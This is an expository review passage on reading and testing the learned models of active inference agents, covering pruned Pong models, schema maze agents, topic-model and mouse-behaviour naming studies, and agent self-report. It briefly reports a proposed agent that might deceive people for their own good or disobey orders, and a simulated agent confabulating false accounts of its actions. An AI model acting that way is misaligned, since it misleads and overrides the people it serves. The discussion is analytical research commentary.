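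Next, the agent fills in its tables using only stretches of play that include at least one reward. After each stretch, the program removes states that don't lead to a rewarded state, leaving a set of loops that run from one reward to the next. In the last phase, the agent uses this model to play and still adds to it when it meets something new.

A small example shows how the pruning works. Suppose the model has five states:

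| State | What it stands for | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ball falling towards the paddle | 2 |
| 2 | Hit, with a reward | 3 |
| 3 | Ball rising | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | Ball falling out of reach | 5 |
| 5 | Miss, with a punishment | Start of a new game |

The agent treats punishment as a constraint, so it rules out any path through state 5. State 4 then leads nowhere, so the agent removes it too. States 1, 2 and 3 remain in the model and form a loop.

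Unlike Bayesian model reduction, this pruning removes states because they do not help the agent reach a goal, however strong the evidence that they exist. It removes state 4 even though that state may have occurred hundreds of times. The finished model therefore shows how to succeed, and someone who read it as a description of the game would think that a rising ball always comes back within reach.

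Such a model makes it easier to predict what the agent will do. The agent plans by working backwards from its goals, finding the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches its current state. It then takes the shortest route to the nearest goal. A person with the transition table could trace the same route by hand, as long as the agent was sure which state it was in. It is harder to work out what each state stands for, because a reader has to look that up in the levels below.

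The method is presented as growing a model from nothing, although it also prunes the model repeatedly. AXIOM also grows and prunes its model. In both methods, one rule adds states and another removes them, so a reader needs to know both rules to understand why a state is missing.

### One structure for many mazes

The models above learn one game at a time. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent can apply a structure it has discovered to a new situation. They call such a structure a schema, meaning the pattern shared by tasks that differ in their details.

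Their task comes from an experiment with rodents. A maze has nine wells in a three-by-three grid, and four of them are goals, A, B, C and D. The animal gets a reward at each goal only if it visits them in order, returning to A after D. The goals change places in every new block of trials, but the order remains a cycle of four.

The agent has two levels. The lower level is a map of the maze that the agent learned beforehand. The maze has 105 locations but only six tile colours, so a colour alone doesn't show where the agent is. The map distinguishes locations by which moves lead to which colours, and Van de Maele and colleagues report that it correctly recovered how the 105 locations connect. The upper level represents progress through the task as a cycle from one goal to the next.

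A separate table between the two levels, called the grounding likelihood, gives the location of each goal. When a new block begins, the agent keeps the cycle and relearns only this table. If it finds a reward, it adds a large amount to the tally for that location. If it expected a reward and finds none, it adds a small amount to the tally for every other location.

Van de Maele and colleagues tested the agent on 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. Versions that learned the cycle from the first block alone, or while they performed the task, came close to the best possible reward. The researchers also trained comparison agents that had the same map but no separate table for the goals' locations. One was trained beforehand on 20 of the blocks and did much worse overall. Another, trained on all 40, matched the schema-based agents on average but never mastered three of the blocks.

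An agent without a schema learned a separate cycle for each block, with states such as "reward in the upper left well, in block 2". If it kept one cycle for each of the 40 blocks, it would need 160 goal states. The schema-based agent has one cycle of four states and a short list of locations to look up, so its model is far easier for a person to survey. Both agents collect about the same reward, so you can't tell from their scores which kind of model each one has.

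The names also carry over to other mazes, unlike the names for events in the birdsong model. Someone who has read the cycle in one maze can predict that, once the agent has found all four goals in another, it will go straight from D back to A instead of searching. This nearly meets the last of the four tests, because the names were chosen without using the second maze. The agent does behave this way in the simulations, though no reader was involved.

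### What the designers supplied

The designers' choices made it much easier for the agent to find such a tidy structure. They gave it two levels, had the upper level learn only from rewarded moments, and limited that level to a single action, "move to the next goal". The upper level then only had to learn a repeating sequence.

Such choices matter in a harder version of the task, where the second and fourth goals are in the same place, so the order is A, B, C, B. When the agent reaches B, it has to know whether it came from A or C. The original agent struggled because it had only one state for a reward at B. The researchers then allowed two states for each observation, and the agent learned the right cycle.

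Those two B states predict that the agent will see the same location, so a reader can tell them apart only by their neighbours in the cycle. Good names for them would be "B on the way to C" and "B on the way to A". For states like these, the transition table is more informative than the likelihood table.

Van de Maele and colleagues also built a version that remembers its tables of goal locations. It creates a new table when none of the existing ones explains the rewards well enough to meet a threshold the researchers chose. In a run where blocks could repeat, it usually created one table for each distinct arrangement and reused that table when the arrangement returned. The researchers knew which blocks were repeats, so this is another case of recovering a known answer. The agent had only one schema, however, and couldn't have formed a second for a task with a different order. The researchers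 leave that extension to future work.

### The comparison with frontal cortex

In El-Gaby and colleagues' rodent experiment, many neurons in the frontal cortex responded to how far the animal had progressed towards its next goal, whichever goal that was. Some fired early, some midway and some near the end. Van de Maele and colleagues find a similar pattern when they plot how close their agent expects to be to its goal. They also relate the lower level's map to place cells in the hippocampus.

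The comparison is qualitative, as they acknowledge, and they chose which of the model's quantities to compare with which neurons. In the simple version they simulate, progress amounts to distance from the goal. A planner that measures distance will produce a rising signal each time it approaches the goal, so the resemblance is weak evidence that rodents use the same kind of model.

The model and the rodent recordings differ most clearly at the upper level. In the model, the state for goal A keeps its meaning from one block to the next. In the rodents, neurons changed which goal they responded to most when the goals moved, and the experiment found none that represented the same goal across blocks. The researchers note that other studies have reported such neurons in monkeys. The rodent recordings show no counterpart to the model's upper-level states, which are the ones a person would find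 easiest to name.

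## Studies of people reading discovered structure

Nobody appears to have published a study in which people other than the researchers name the states of a learned active inference model or use those states to predict what the agent will do. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* uses an active inference model to represent people looking at a chart, and the researchers specify the model's states, so it isn't such a study despite its title.

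Such a study would not be hard to run. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a suitable design for another kind of agent, a randomised trial with 70 people. In it, 37 people receive explanations drawn from the agent's learned world model and 33 serve as controls. The trial mainly tests whether the explanations help people recognise what caused the agent's mistakes. The same design would work with AXIOM's clusters or the events of a renormalising model. For now, the nearest evidence comes from people reading other models, which describe collections of text, the prices of flats and the movements of mice.

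### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

A topic model represents each document as a mixture of hidden topics, each with its own probability for every word. A topic is therefore much like a column of the likelihood table, and it has no name until a reader supplies one. A topic is easy to name if its most probable words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting".

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested how often topics make this kind of sense to people. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight online workers to pick the odd one out. When the five words share a theme, the intruder is obvious. In one poor topic, seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words.

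A second task tested how the model assigns topics to documents. People saw a document's title and opening sentences alongside four topics. According to the model, three of the topics were prominent in the document and one wasn't, and people again had to find the intruder.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. They set aside a fifth of the documents to test how well each model predicted new text. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, gave the words that appeared in those documents the best average rank in five of six comparisons. Yet people generally did worst with its topics on both tasks. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower human scores.

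This matters for any method that selects a model by its evidence, because log evidence is a sum of predictions, each made from the observations before it:

ln P(o₁, …, oₙ) = ln P(o₁) + ln P(o₂ | o₁) + … + ln P(oₙ | o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

Model evidence isn't the same as performance on held-out documents, but both depend on how well a model predicts observations, whether or not its states make sense to anyone. A large difference in prediction can also look small when measured per word. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the correlated model beat the standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), by 0.039 nats per word. If the held-out fifth contained about 600,000 words, the total difference was about 24,000 nats, while the usual threshold for preferring one model over another is three. Selection by prediction would therefore have strongly favored the correlated model, even though it was less readable.

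The result has two weaknesses, though. The intruder comes from another topic of the same model, so the questions may be harder for a model with closely related topics, as Chang and colleagues point out. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) also showed a flaw in how they scored the second task. The score compares the probability the model gives to the true intruder with the probability it gives to the topic people chose. If a model gives every topic nearly the same probability, these two are always close, and the model gets a nearly perfect score whatever people answer.

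The word task would transfer easily to an active inference model. For the handwritten digits, a study could show people five images that the model assigns to style 31 of the digit 8 and one that it assigns to style 30. If people can't find the odd one out, they have no basis for giving the two styles different names. But success would show only that the five images look alike, and people might still not know what the model does with the style.

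### Can a formula replace the readers?

Developers of topic models soon replaced human judges with automatic scores, mostly based on how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had systematically tested this on people.

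The researchers then ran the missing test, with at least 15 people per topic because they calculated that eight were too few to compare models reliably. That calculation also casts doubt on the ranking in the 2009 experiment. One neural model clearly had the best automatic score. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in its topics, but they rated the topics from LDA higher. Even the best automatic scores found a significant difference between models about a fifth of the time when people's judgments showed no meaningful one. Counting an agent's states, or measuring how sparse their tables are, would probably be a similarly unreliable way to measure their legibility.

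The results also depended on what readers knew. One topic contained words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The topic makes sense to someone who knows that the *New York Times* prints property listings. An agent's state could likewise look arbitrary to an outsider but obvious to whoever built the game, so a fair test needs readers who know the agent's world but not its model.

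People also find topics easier to read when a person helped make them. In *Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019), users spotted intruders more easily in topics adjusted by hand than in topics generated automatically, even when someone else had made the adjustments.

### Naming a topic and then using the name

People can find an intruder without naming the topic. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) asked people to name a topic after reading its 15 top words and seven example documents. Each person then judged how well seven more documents fitted the name. This is closer to real use than finding an intruder, because the name has to work on new examples.

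The table shows how much people agreed on those judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each model's figure is an average over eight topics, with at least three people per topic. The last row comes from a pilot study that used six categories from Wikipedia's labels instead of discovered topics.

| Source of the groups | Wikipedia articles | Summaries of US bills |
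|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| A neural topic model | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Clusters of similar documents | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Wikipedia's own labels | 0.80 | not tested |

The high figure in the last row suggests that people understood the task and that the lower figures reflect less coherent topics. Scores varied so much between topics that the researchers advise against ranking the models by this measure. The bills were clearly harder for everyone. One topic had the top words "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", and its names included "Proposed employee protections" and "Individual Protection Laws". Someone using the second name would accept many bills that someone using the first would reject.

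People can agree with each other about a model without understanding it. LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic fit better. People who agreed on the topic's name then rightly said that the document didn't belong. The name described most of the topic, but people couldn't use it to predict what the model would do with a document that fit no topic well. The same problem arises whenever an agent with a limited number of states encounters something new.

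Hoyle and colleagues gave the same tasks to language models. On single documents, GPT-4o mini had a 56% chance of judging at least as well as a randomly chosen person for Wikipedia, and a 65% chance for the bills. The smallest Llama model had only a 22% and 30% chance. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human judge, and newer models would probably do better. This makes it practical to label every state in a large model, a task volunteers would not want to do.

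Applying this to agents raises two difficulties. Topics consist of words, which language models handle well, but an agent's states may stand for patches of pixels or kinds of motion. Each language model also stands in for a single person, but disagreement among several people is one of the best signs that a topic is incoherent, and a confident label from one model can hide that disagreement.

### Predicting a model that hides nothing

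*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much it helps people to see a whole model whose variables already have names. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used two features of the flat for some participants and eight for others. Both versions made the same prediction for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

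In the first two experiments, people had to guess what the model would predict for a new flat. Those who saw the two-feature formula did best, which supports the idea that a small, visible model is easier to predict. But those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. Showing the formula therefore helped only when the model was small, and AXIOM's model is probably much larger than either of these, with hundreds of clusters.

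The experiments also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula badly overpriced it, because it added the same amount for every bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the flat was unusual. The researchers suspect that the visible numbers distracted people from the flat. If so, someone checking an agent's decision might do better to look at the situation and decide what the agent should do before opening the model.

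Of these studies, this one comes closest to the test of prediction, because people had to say in advance what a model would do. But it was an easy version of that test, since "number of bathrooms" needs no interpretation, a linear formula has no memory, and nobody had to work out which state the model was in. A reader of discovered states has to interpret the states, take the model's memory into account, and work out which state it is in before predicting what it will do.

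Studies of agents more often ask people whether they feel they understand. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed participants causal graphs that explain how agents in a game behave. Participants rated graphs of a single situation 4.63 on average for helping them understand the agents and 4.00 for making the agents predictable, apparently out of five. All the averages in the excerpted results are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that only eight people gave ratings. Ratings are also weak evidence of understanding. In the first flat-price experiment, people reported more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

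### Naming what a mouse is doing

Researchers routinely name the states of some models, and of these, the closest to a discrete active inference agent come from neuroscience. Motion sequencing, or MoSeq, divides a recording of an animal into brief movements, which its developers call syllables. It uses a hidden Markov model much like the sticky one that separated speakers in a meeting, except that each state stands for a movement instead of a voice. Unlike an active inference agent, the model has no actions or preferences, and researchers name its states afterwards by watching clips.

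Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, filmed mice with a depth camera and found about 60 such movements, of which 51 covered 95% of the frames. Names such as "walk", "pause" and "low rear" (rearing is standing on the hind legs) were easy to assign. Rerunning the program from 15 random starting points gave very similar results, with an R² of 0.94. Models that predicted new recordings less well were also much less consistent, with an R² below 0.4. Good prediction and stable states can therefore occur together, whereas Chang and colleagues found a conflict between prediction and meaning.

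The researchers could also check some names against measurements, so the evidence for those names went beyond a few clips. Mice in the states they called "freezing" moved at an average of 0.14 millimetres per second, compared with about 35 in the other states. The most common sequence of three freezing states occurred 716 times in 300 minutes when the mice could smell a fox, and 17 times in 480 minutes when they couldn't.

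Mice with one copy of a certain mutation look normal to human observers, but four of the states, which involve pausing and bobbing the head, occurred more often in them than in other mice. The researchers might never have looked for this difference if they had started from a list of familiar behaviours.

### How stable the names and boundaries are

Researchers have to choose the timescale of the movements the model identifies. Wiltschko and colleagues set it to find movements shorter than a second, because separate analyses of the recordings had pointed to that timescale. In *Keypoint-MoSeq*, Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024) compared different settings on running flies. A short timescale divided each stride into six states, a longer one divided it into two, and a still longer one gave a single state for the whole stride. All three descriptions are accurate, so the choice depends on what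 the reader wants to know.

The states a model finds also depend on the kind of recording. When Weinreb and colleagues tracked points on a mouse's body in two dimensions, the model found one state for turning and one for rearing. With three-dimensional tracking, it found three states for turning and six for rearing, and with depth video it divided them further. "Rearing" was a good name for the single state, but it would be too vague for any of the six.

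Weinreb and colleagues developed their version because the older one often treated tracking errors as changes in behaviour. The new version found 25 states that human observers could easily tell apart. The boundaries between states still shift slightly between random seeds, so the researchers recommend running it several times and choosing a result that agrees well with the rest. In recordings of two mice together, each of 20 runs produced at least one state specific to each of the three human-labelled behaviours (mounting, investigation and attack).

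Names are less reliable when researchers try to give one to every state. Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, used the same program and named 32 states from 24 clips each. They chose the names before the main analysis, so that the results couldn't influence them, and published how many clips fitted each description. For the 30 states with a published count, an average of 18.5 of the 24 clips (77%) fitted, with a range of 8 to 23. Seven of the 32 names include the word "unclear".

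Even these figures probably overstate how well the descriptions fit, because the researchers chose and scored each description using the same clips. Many of the names are also too similar to distinguish the states. Seven begin with "turn right", and four of those are "turn right stationary" with or without a number. Someone who saw a mouse turn right on the spot couldn't tell from the names which of the four states the model would infer. There seems to be no published figure for how often independent observers give such states the same names.

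Ritter and colleagues also looked for states that corresponded to social behaviours, such as approaching another mouse or leaving it, which were the categories they most wanted to find. Eight of the 32 states became more or less common when a second mouse was present, but no state or sequence of states matched a particular social behaviour.

Naming states is easier when the behaviour is narrow. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* applied the same program to mice and macaques reaching for something. The program found five states. Three matched reaching, grasping and pulling back, and the other two were very rare. *Sniff-synchronized, gradient-guided olfactory search by freely moving mice* used a similar model on mice following a smell. Adding states kept improving the model's predictions of new trials up to 100 states, the most the researchers tried. As with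 digits and brain cells, prediction alone didn't lead to a number of states that a person would choose.

Birdsong gives a rough idea of how much the boundaries between units matter, since experts have labels for the units. *A deep learning approach for the analysis of birdsong* grouped the sounds of 35 birds by similarity, without using those labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.87 against the experts' labels when people had marked where each sound began and ended. When programs marked the boundaries instead, the score fell to 0.80 or 0.77, depending on the program.

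Researchers name mouse states by watching the mice, but they don't appear to have tested whether the names help anyone predict what a mouse will do next. Such predictions would be limited, because in the recordings of Wiltschko and colleagues, knowing the current state still left 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the next one, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely states. A simulated agent might be easier to predict, because a reader can also inspect its preferences and the way it plans. But its states are harder to name by watching, because they are part of the calculation that produces its behaviour rather than summaries of visible movements, and two quite different states can lead to the same move.

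## What an inspected model says about the agent's beliefs

Someone who has named an agent's states still has to work out what the agent believes about them. In the toy game with moving shapes, the agent's belief about the present is a posterior over the current state, such as 90% for row 4 and 10% for row 5. The tables A and B hold longer-lasting estimates, such as a 98% chance that a push upwards moves the shape up one row, and the Dirichlet counts show how much evidence supports each estimate. The preferences are also probabilities, but they describe what the agent tries to bring about, so it is not a contradiction for an agent to give a reward 98% in its preferences while predicting only a 5% chance of getting one.

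An agent can also have beliefs only about distinctions that its model represents. Some of the agents that learned about animals ended up with a single state for hawks and parrots. Such an agent has no belief about whether the two birds are the same, because nothing in its model stands for either bird alone. Another agent might tell hawks from parrots by their calls and give each a 50% chance of being grey. That agent believes that the two birds don't differ in colour. Both agents expect half of all large birds to be grey, so their predictions about colour look the same.

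The two agents differ in what they can be curious about. The second agent may listen for a call to find out which bird is in front of it. The first agent can't expect to learn this from any observation, because it has no separate states for the two birds.

A reader can fairly call a missing transition a belief when the agent can represent the change and expects it not to happen. Suppose a model has states for all three shapes in the toy game, and its tallies record 500 occasions on which a shape stayed the same and none on which it changed. With starting counts of 1/16, the chance of a change to any particular other shape is about one in 8,000. With no observations, the same starting counts would give each shape a probability of one third.

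### Predictions learned only from success

The Pong model in *From pixels to planning* is harder to interpret, because the researchers built it only from stretches of random play without a miss. The model has no state for a miss, so the agent has no belief about missing. The lack of a path to a miss in the transition table therefore doesn't show that the agent thinks it can't miss.

Friston and colleagues explain that when a model can predict only paths to a reward, its predictions also specify the next action. For example, the prediction that the paddle will be under the ball also serves as an instruction to put it there, although nothing in the model represents the movement that does so.

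Selecting successes does little harm to predictions about the paddle, because the agent controls it, but it can also distort predictions about things the agent doesn't control. Suppose a ball bounces left or right with equal probability, and a random player catches every ball that goes left but only one in five that go right. Out of 100 bounces, the player catches on average 50 on the left and 10 on the right. If the researchers keep only the catches, 50 of the 60 remaining balls went left, and the model will give a left bounce a probability of 83%.

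The 83% is wrong as a forecast, because the agent can't change how the ball bounces. It isn't a preference either, since nobody wanted the ball to go left. The Dirichlet counts wouldn't reveal the problem, because more data selected in the same way would only make the agent surer of the 83%. To spot it, a reader has to know how the researchers chose the data. The distortion is probably small in the actual Pong game, where the ball moves predictably, but it could be larger in the same paper's Breakout-like game, which puts the ball in a random position after a miss or a reset.

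The Pong agent keeps part of its goal in a separate list of events that contain a hit. The researchers mark these events because there are several routes from one hit to the next, and the planner works backwards from the marked events. The model has 233 events, and from nearly all of them the agent can reach a hit within 16 further events. A reader who looked only at the list would miss the other part of the goal, which the researchers built in by leaving everything else out of the model.

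The Breakout-like agent sometimes misses because the researchers made its paddle occasionally depart from the predicted movement. It recovers by waiting until it recognises an event that leads to a reward. Until then, none of the events its posterior covers includes what has just happened, so even the most probable one may misdescribe the game.

An agent can instead learn from all of the play and keep its preferences in a separate table. Its transition table then gives each bounce a 50% probability and includes the paths that lead to misses, while its preference table gives hits a higher probability than misses. A reader can therefore inspect the agent's expectations and preferences separately. If someone reversed the preferences, the agent should start dodging the ball, with no change to its transition table. The same reversal would not work on the model built from successes, because that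 model contains no paths to misses for the planner to choose.

### Models that suit the agent's goals

Even when preferences are stored in a separate table, they affect what the agent learns, because they affect where it goes. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) studied this in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, using a simulated bacterium that searches for the source of a chemical. The bacterium senses only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it faces. It can run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. To reach the source, it should run when the concentration is rising and tumble when it is falling.

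The model has one hidden state for "rising" and one for "falling", and the observations reveal which is correct. A separate vector holds the preference for rising concentrations. The agent starts with random tables and has to learn what tends to follow each of the two actions in each state.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning, training 300 models for each way at each length of training. They measured each model's accuracy by its distance from the tables an agent would learn from unlimited experience of every action in every state. They then started each agent 400 units from the source and ran it for 1,000 steps. In this test, all the agents chose actions using both preferences and information gain, so any differences came from the models they had learned.

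| How the agent chose actions while learning | Accuracy of the tables | Performance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| By preferences and information gain | Below the two strategies that ignored preferences | Finished near the source after the least training |
| By preferences only | Lowest | Hardly better than with untrained tables |
| By information gain only | Highest, level with random choice | Good, but needed more training |
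| At random | Highest, level with information gain only | Good, but needed more training |

The agents that did best after little training did not have the most accurate tables. They had spent much of their time running towards the source, so they learned mostly about running in a rising concentration. When the researchers reversed the preferences, the agents learned mostly about running in a falling concentration instead.

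This makes the less important parts of such a model easy to misread. If the agent hardly ever runs in a falling concentration, its estimate of what would happen is mostly its random starting value. A reader could normally spot such an estimate by its low Dirichlet counts. But the researchers used a learning rate of 0.001, so it takes 1,000 fully certain observations to raise a count by one, and a low count doesn't necessarily mean the agent has little experience.

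Accuracy also depends on who chooses the action. Agents that followed only their preferences had the least accurate tables overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. Someone could therefore use such a model to anticipate the agent's normal behaviour but still learn little from it about how the world works.

After 4,000 steps of training, 36% of the models learned from preferences alone failed to bring the agent even 50 units closer to the source. Tschantz and colleagues inspected one of the failed models and found a false belief in its tables, that when the concentration was rising, tumbling was more likely than running to keep it rising. The agent therefore kept tumbling and never gathered the evidence that would have corrected the belief.

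This is a good example of explaining behaviour by reading a model, but the states were easy to read because there were only two and the designers had named both.

The researchers then gave a model with this kind of false belief to an agent that also valued information. It tumbled for about 900 steps, learning less and less from tumbling, until it expected to learn more from running. It tried running, found that the concentration was still rising, and kept running. To predict this change, a reader would have needed to know the agent's rule for choosing actions as well as the tables and the preferences.

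Tschantz and colleagues conclude that their agents behave well because their models depart from the truth. They argue partly that a preference for rising concentrations is false as a prediction. That is correct, but a reader who treats the preference as a goal has no reason to call it false. As for the learned errors, ignoring irrelevant transitions saved training time, but agents with more accurate models also reached the source after longer training. The results therefore suggest that this task does not require a model that is accurate about everything, which is a weaker claim than that errors help.

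### Who has the model?

Philosophers disagree about whether creatures actually have the generative models that this literature uses to describe them. A neuroscientist may explain a rat's choices with transition and preference tables, but the rat's brain might contain nothing like them.

One side argues that brains do contain such models. Gładziejewski (2016), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, defends this view for predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. He argues that the theory's models guide action, can work independently of the present situation, share the structure of what they represent, and let the system detect its own errors.

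*Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (Kiefer and Hohwy, 2018) adds two ways to measure misrepresentation. The first compares the system's approximate beliefs with the beliefs that its own generative model implies. If the model implies 90% for one state and 10% for another, but the approximation gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.31 nats. The second compares the system's beliefs with the facts. Both matter because the failed bacterium could calculate perfectly from its tables and still be wrong about running, since the tables were wrong.

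Ramstead and colleagues disagree in *A tale of two densities*. They argue that researchers have systematically misunderstood generative models in active inference by confusing the theory with others that centre on the brain. In their view, we should not treat a generative model as an internal map that resembles the world. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* uses the idea of having a model so broadly that an observer can attribute an implicit generative model to anything with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that statistically separates its inside from its surroundings. That would include many things that store no tables.

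Critics have objected to this last step. In *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews argues that the free energy principle, the mathematical basis of active inference, is a formal structure that describes no particular system until a scientist adds an interpretation. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a scientist making inferences with a model from an organism making inferences within one. They argue that a scientist's success with a model can't establish that the organism makes inferences within it, unless further philosophical assumptions are added.

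Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the principle is a model of systems that look as if they are modelling their surroundings. They argue that describing systems this way doesn't confuse a scientist's map with the territory. But this "as if" description leaves the critics' main question open, since a system can behave as if it had a transition table without storing one.

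The agents in this reference have their tensors in a computer's memory, the program calculates with them, and changing a number can change what the agent does. The models also fit Gładziejewski's description quite well, because the agents plan with them, some agents can generate sequences without any input, and agents can use low model evidence to detect errors. An inspector still has to check which calculations the program performs, because these can differ from the published equations.

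However, the stored tensors don't determine what they are about. *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* separates mathematical content from cognitive content. The mathematical content of a state in the toy game is a set of probabilities for pixels, which anyone can read from the file. Its cognitive content might be "the shape is in row 4", depending on how the agent is connected to its world. If someone connected the bacterium's program to a temperature sensor, the same tables could be about warming and cooling.

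*Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* argues that content of this kind is more than an observer's interpretation, because the system works by exploiting a similarity between its internal structure and the world. This is plausible for a transition table, since plans tend to fail if the table doesn't match how the world changes. But one structure can match many different things, and several structures can sometimes fit the same data equally well. *Moderate Predictive Processing* concludes that the theory's constraints are too weak to determine content and recommends caution. For a software agent, an inspector can investigate how states connect to the world directly, by changing the world and watching which state the agent infers.

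### Agents that report their reasons

A person could ask the agent for its reasons instead of reading the tables. Albarracin and colleagues propose a three-level architecture for this. The first level chooses actions, the second takes the first level's beliefs as its data and directs attention, and the third keeps track of where attention is. A language model would then turn the agent's beliefs into ordinary sentences.

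They argue that this would let an agent explain its decisions and notice possible biases in them, but they didn't build or test the system. They cite a simulation from Parr and Pezzulo's *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (2021) as a proof of concept for self-report.

In that simulation, an agent in a T-shaped maze first visits a cue that shows which arm holds the reward, then collects the reward. Someone then asks it to explain either its first or its second move. A higher level of the model stores both moves and the location of the reward, and uses them to fill in a prepared sentence. When asked about the first move, the agent correctly replies that it did not know where the reward was and explored the cue location. When asked about the second, it replies, also correctly, that it knew where the reward was and went to get it.

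The first answer comes from a link that the designers put in the model. If the question is about the first move and that move was to the cue, the model predicts the words "did not know" and "explored". The agent therefore infers its reason from its move, without using the expected free energy that led to the move. With the same link, an agent that already knew where the reward was and visited the cue out of habit would still report that it hadn't known and had been exploring.

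Parr and Pezzulo also asked the agent to explain its moves when it had not entered the maze. It had no way to answer "I don't know". It first claimed that it had not known where the reward was and yet had gone straight to it, which made little sense. The agent then treated its own words as evidence. When asked again, it said it had guessed wrong, which was consistent but made up.

The researchers regard all explanations of one's own behaviour as confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by evidence, and they suggest adding "I don't know" as a possible answer. Their results give only limited support to the plan for self-reporting agents. The agent gave true reports about a task it had performed and false ones about a task it hadn't, and a listener couldn't tell which reports were true from how sensible the final answer sounded.

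The problem would be worse for states that an algorithm discovered and added to the model. Parr and Pezzulo chose the agent's words and linked them to its states by hand. A language model could easily write a fluent sentence about a discovered state before anyone had established what that state represents.

### Learning what other people want

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, want agents to learn the structure of people's models of the world as well as build their own. In active inference, they write, "expectations are preferences", so an agent that learned how someone models the world would also learn what that person wants and could act accordingly. They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's model assigns to what happens, and harm as the negative of that number.

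This definition assumes that preferences and forecasts are the same thing, so it gives implausible results when someone expects something unwelcome. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 90% chance that the train will be late. The commuter's well-being is ln 0.9, or −0.11 nats, if the train is late and ln 0.1, or −2.30 nats, if it is on time, so by this definition the commuter is better off when the train is late.

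Taking the probabilities from the commuter's preferred version of events, in which trains run on time, would fix the example. But an agent that wanted to help would then have to work out which of the commuter's expectations were preferences, and the definition doesn't include a way to do that.

Watching what people do often isn't enough to tell what they believe from what they want. A person might carry an umbrella because rain is 80% likely and getting wet is a nuisance, or because rain is 20% likely and getting wet would be four times as bad as in the first case. The expected loss is the same, so the choice is the same. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that agents would be curious about people and ask them questions, which could distinguish cases like these.

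As an illustration, the researchers sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The agent prefers outcomes in which people come to little harm, and it tries to reduce its uncertainty about how they are doing. The researchers point out that such an agent might deceive people for their own good or disobey their orders. They suggest limiting what it can do until it understands people well enough.

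Da Costa and colleagues present this as a roadmap and report no experiments. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built structure-learning agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own. They cite AXIOM as evidence that parts of the plan already work, but AXIOM has no model of what another agent believes. They also require the models such agents would use to be interpretable, and say that hierarchies of discrete and continuous models "may be interpretable". Experiments are needed to determine how easily people could read one with discovered states.

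### Checking a reading by changing the model

A reader who thinks they understand part of a model can test this by changing that part, predicting how the agent's behaviour will change, and then running the agent. Parr and Pezzulo discuss the theory behind such interventions. If x causes y, setting x by hand changes y, but setting y by hand doesn't change x. Observing x and y together can't establish which causes the other.

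This is easy to try in the toy game. Suppose the shape is in row 2 and its target is in row 8. The grid wraps around, so the short route is three moves up, through rows 1, 9 and 8, and the long route is six moves down. Suppose someone then edits the transition table so that "up" from row 1 leads back to row 1. The agent no longer expects the grid to wrap around, although it still does. If the agent plans far enough ahead to compare both routes, it should now go down.

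Changing the entry for "up" from row 5 would be a useful control, because neither route uses it. If that edit also sent the agent down, the reader would have misunderstood something. Learning should be off during the test, because the agent might otherwise gradually repair the table from what it sees.

Similar edits can check other kinds of reading in the same situation:

| Reading | Edit | Expected result |
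|---|---|---|
| The agent believes that the shape is in row 2 | Set its current belief to row 6 | The next move is down instead of up |
| The model distinguishes two shapes | Give both shapes the same column in every likelihood table | The agent no longer chooses different targets for them |
| The agent wants the reward | Reverse the preference for it | The agent avoids the target |

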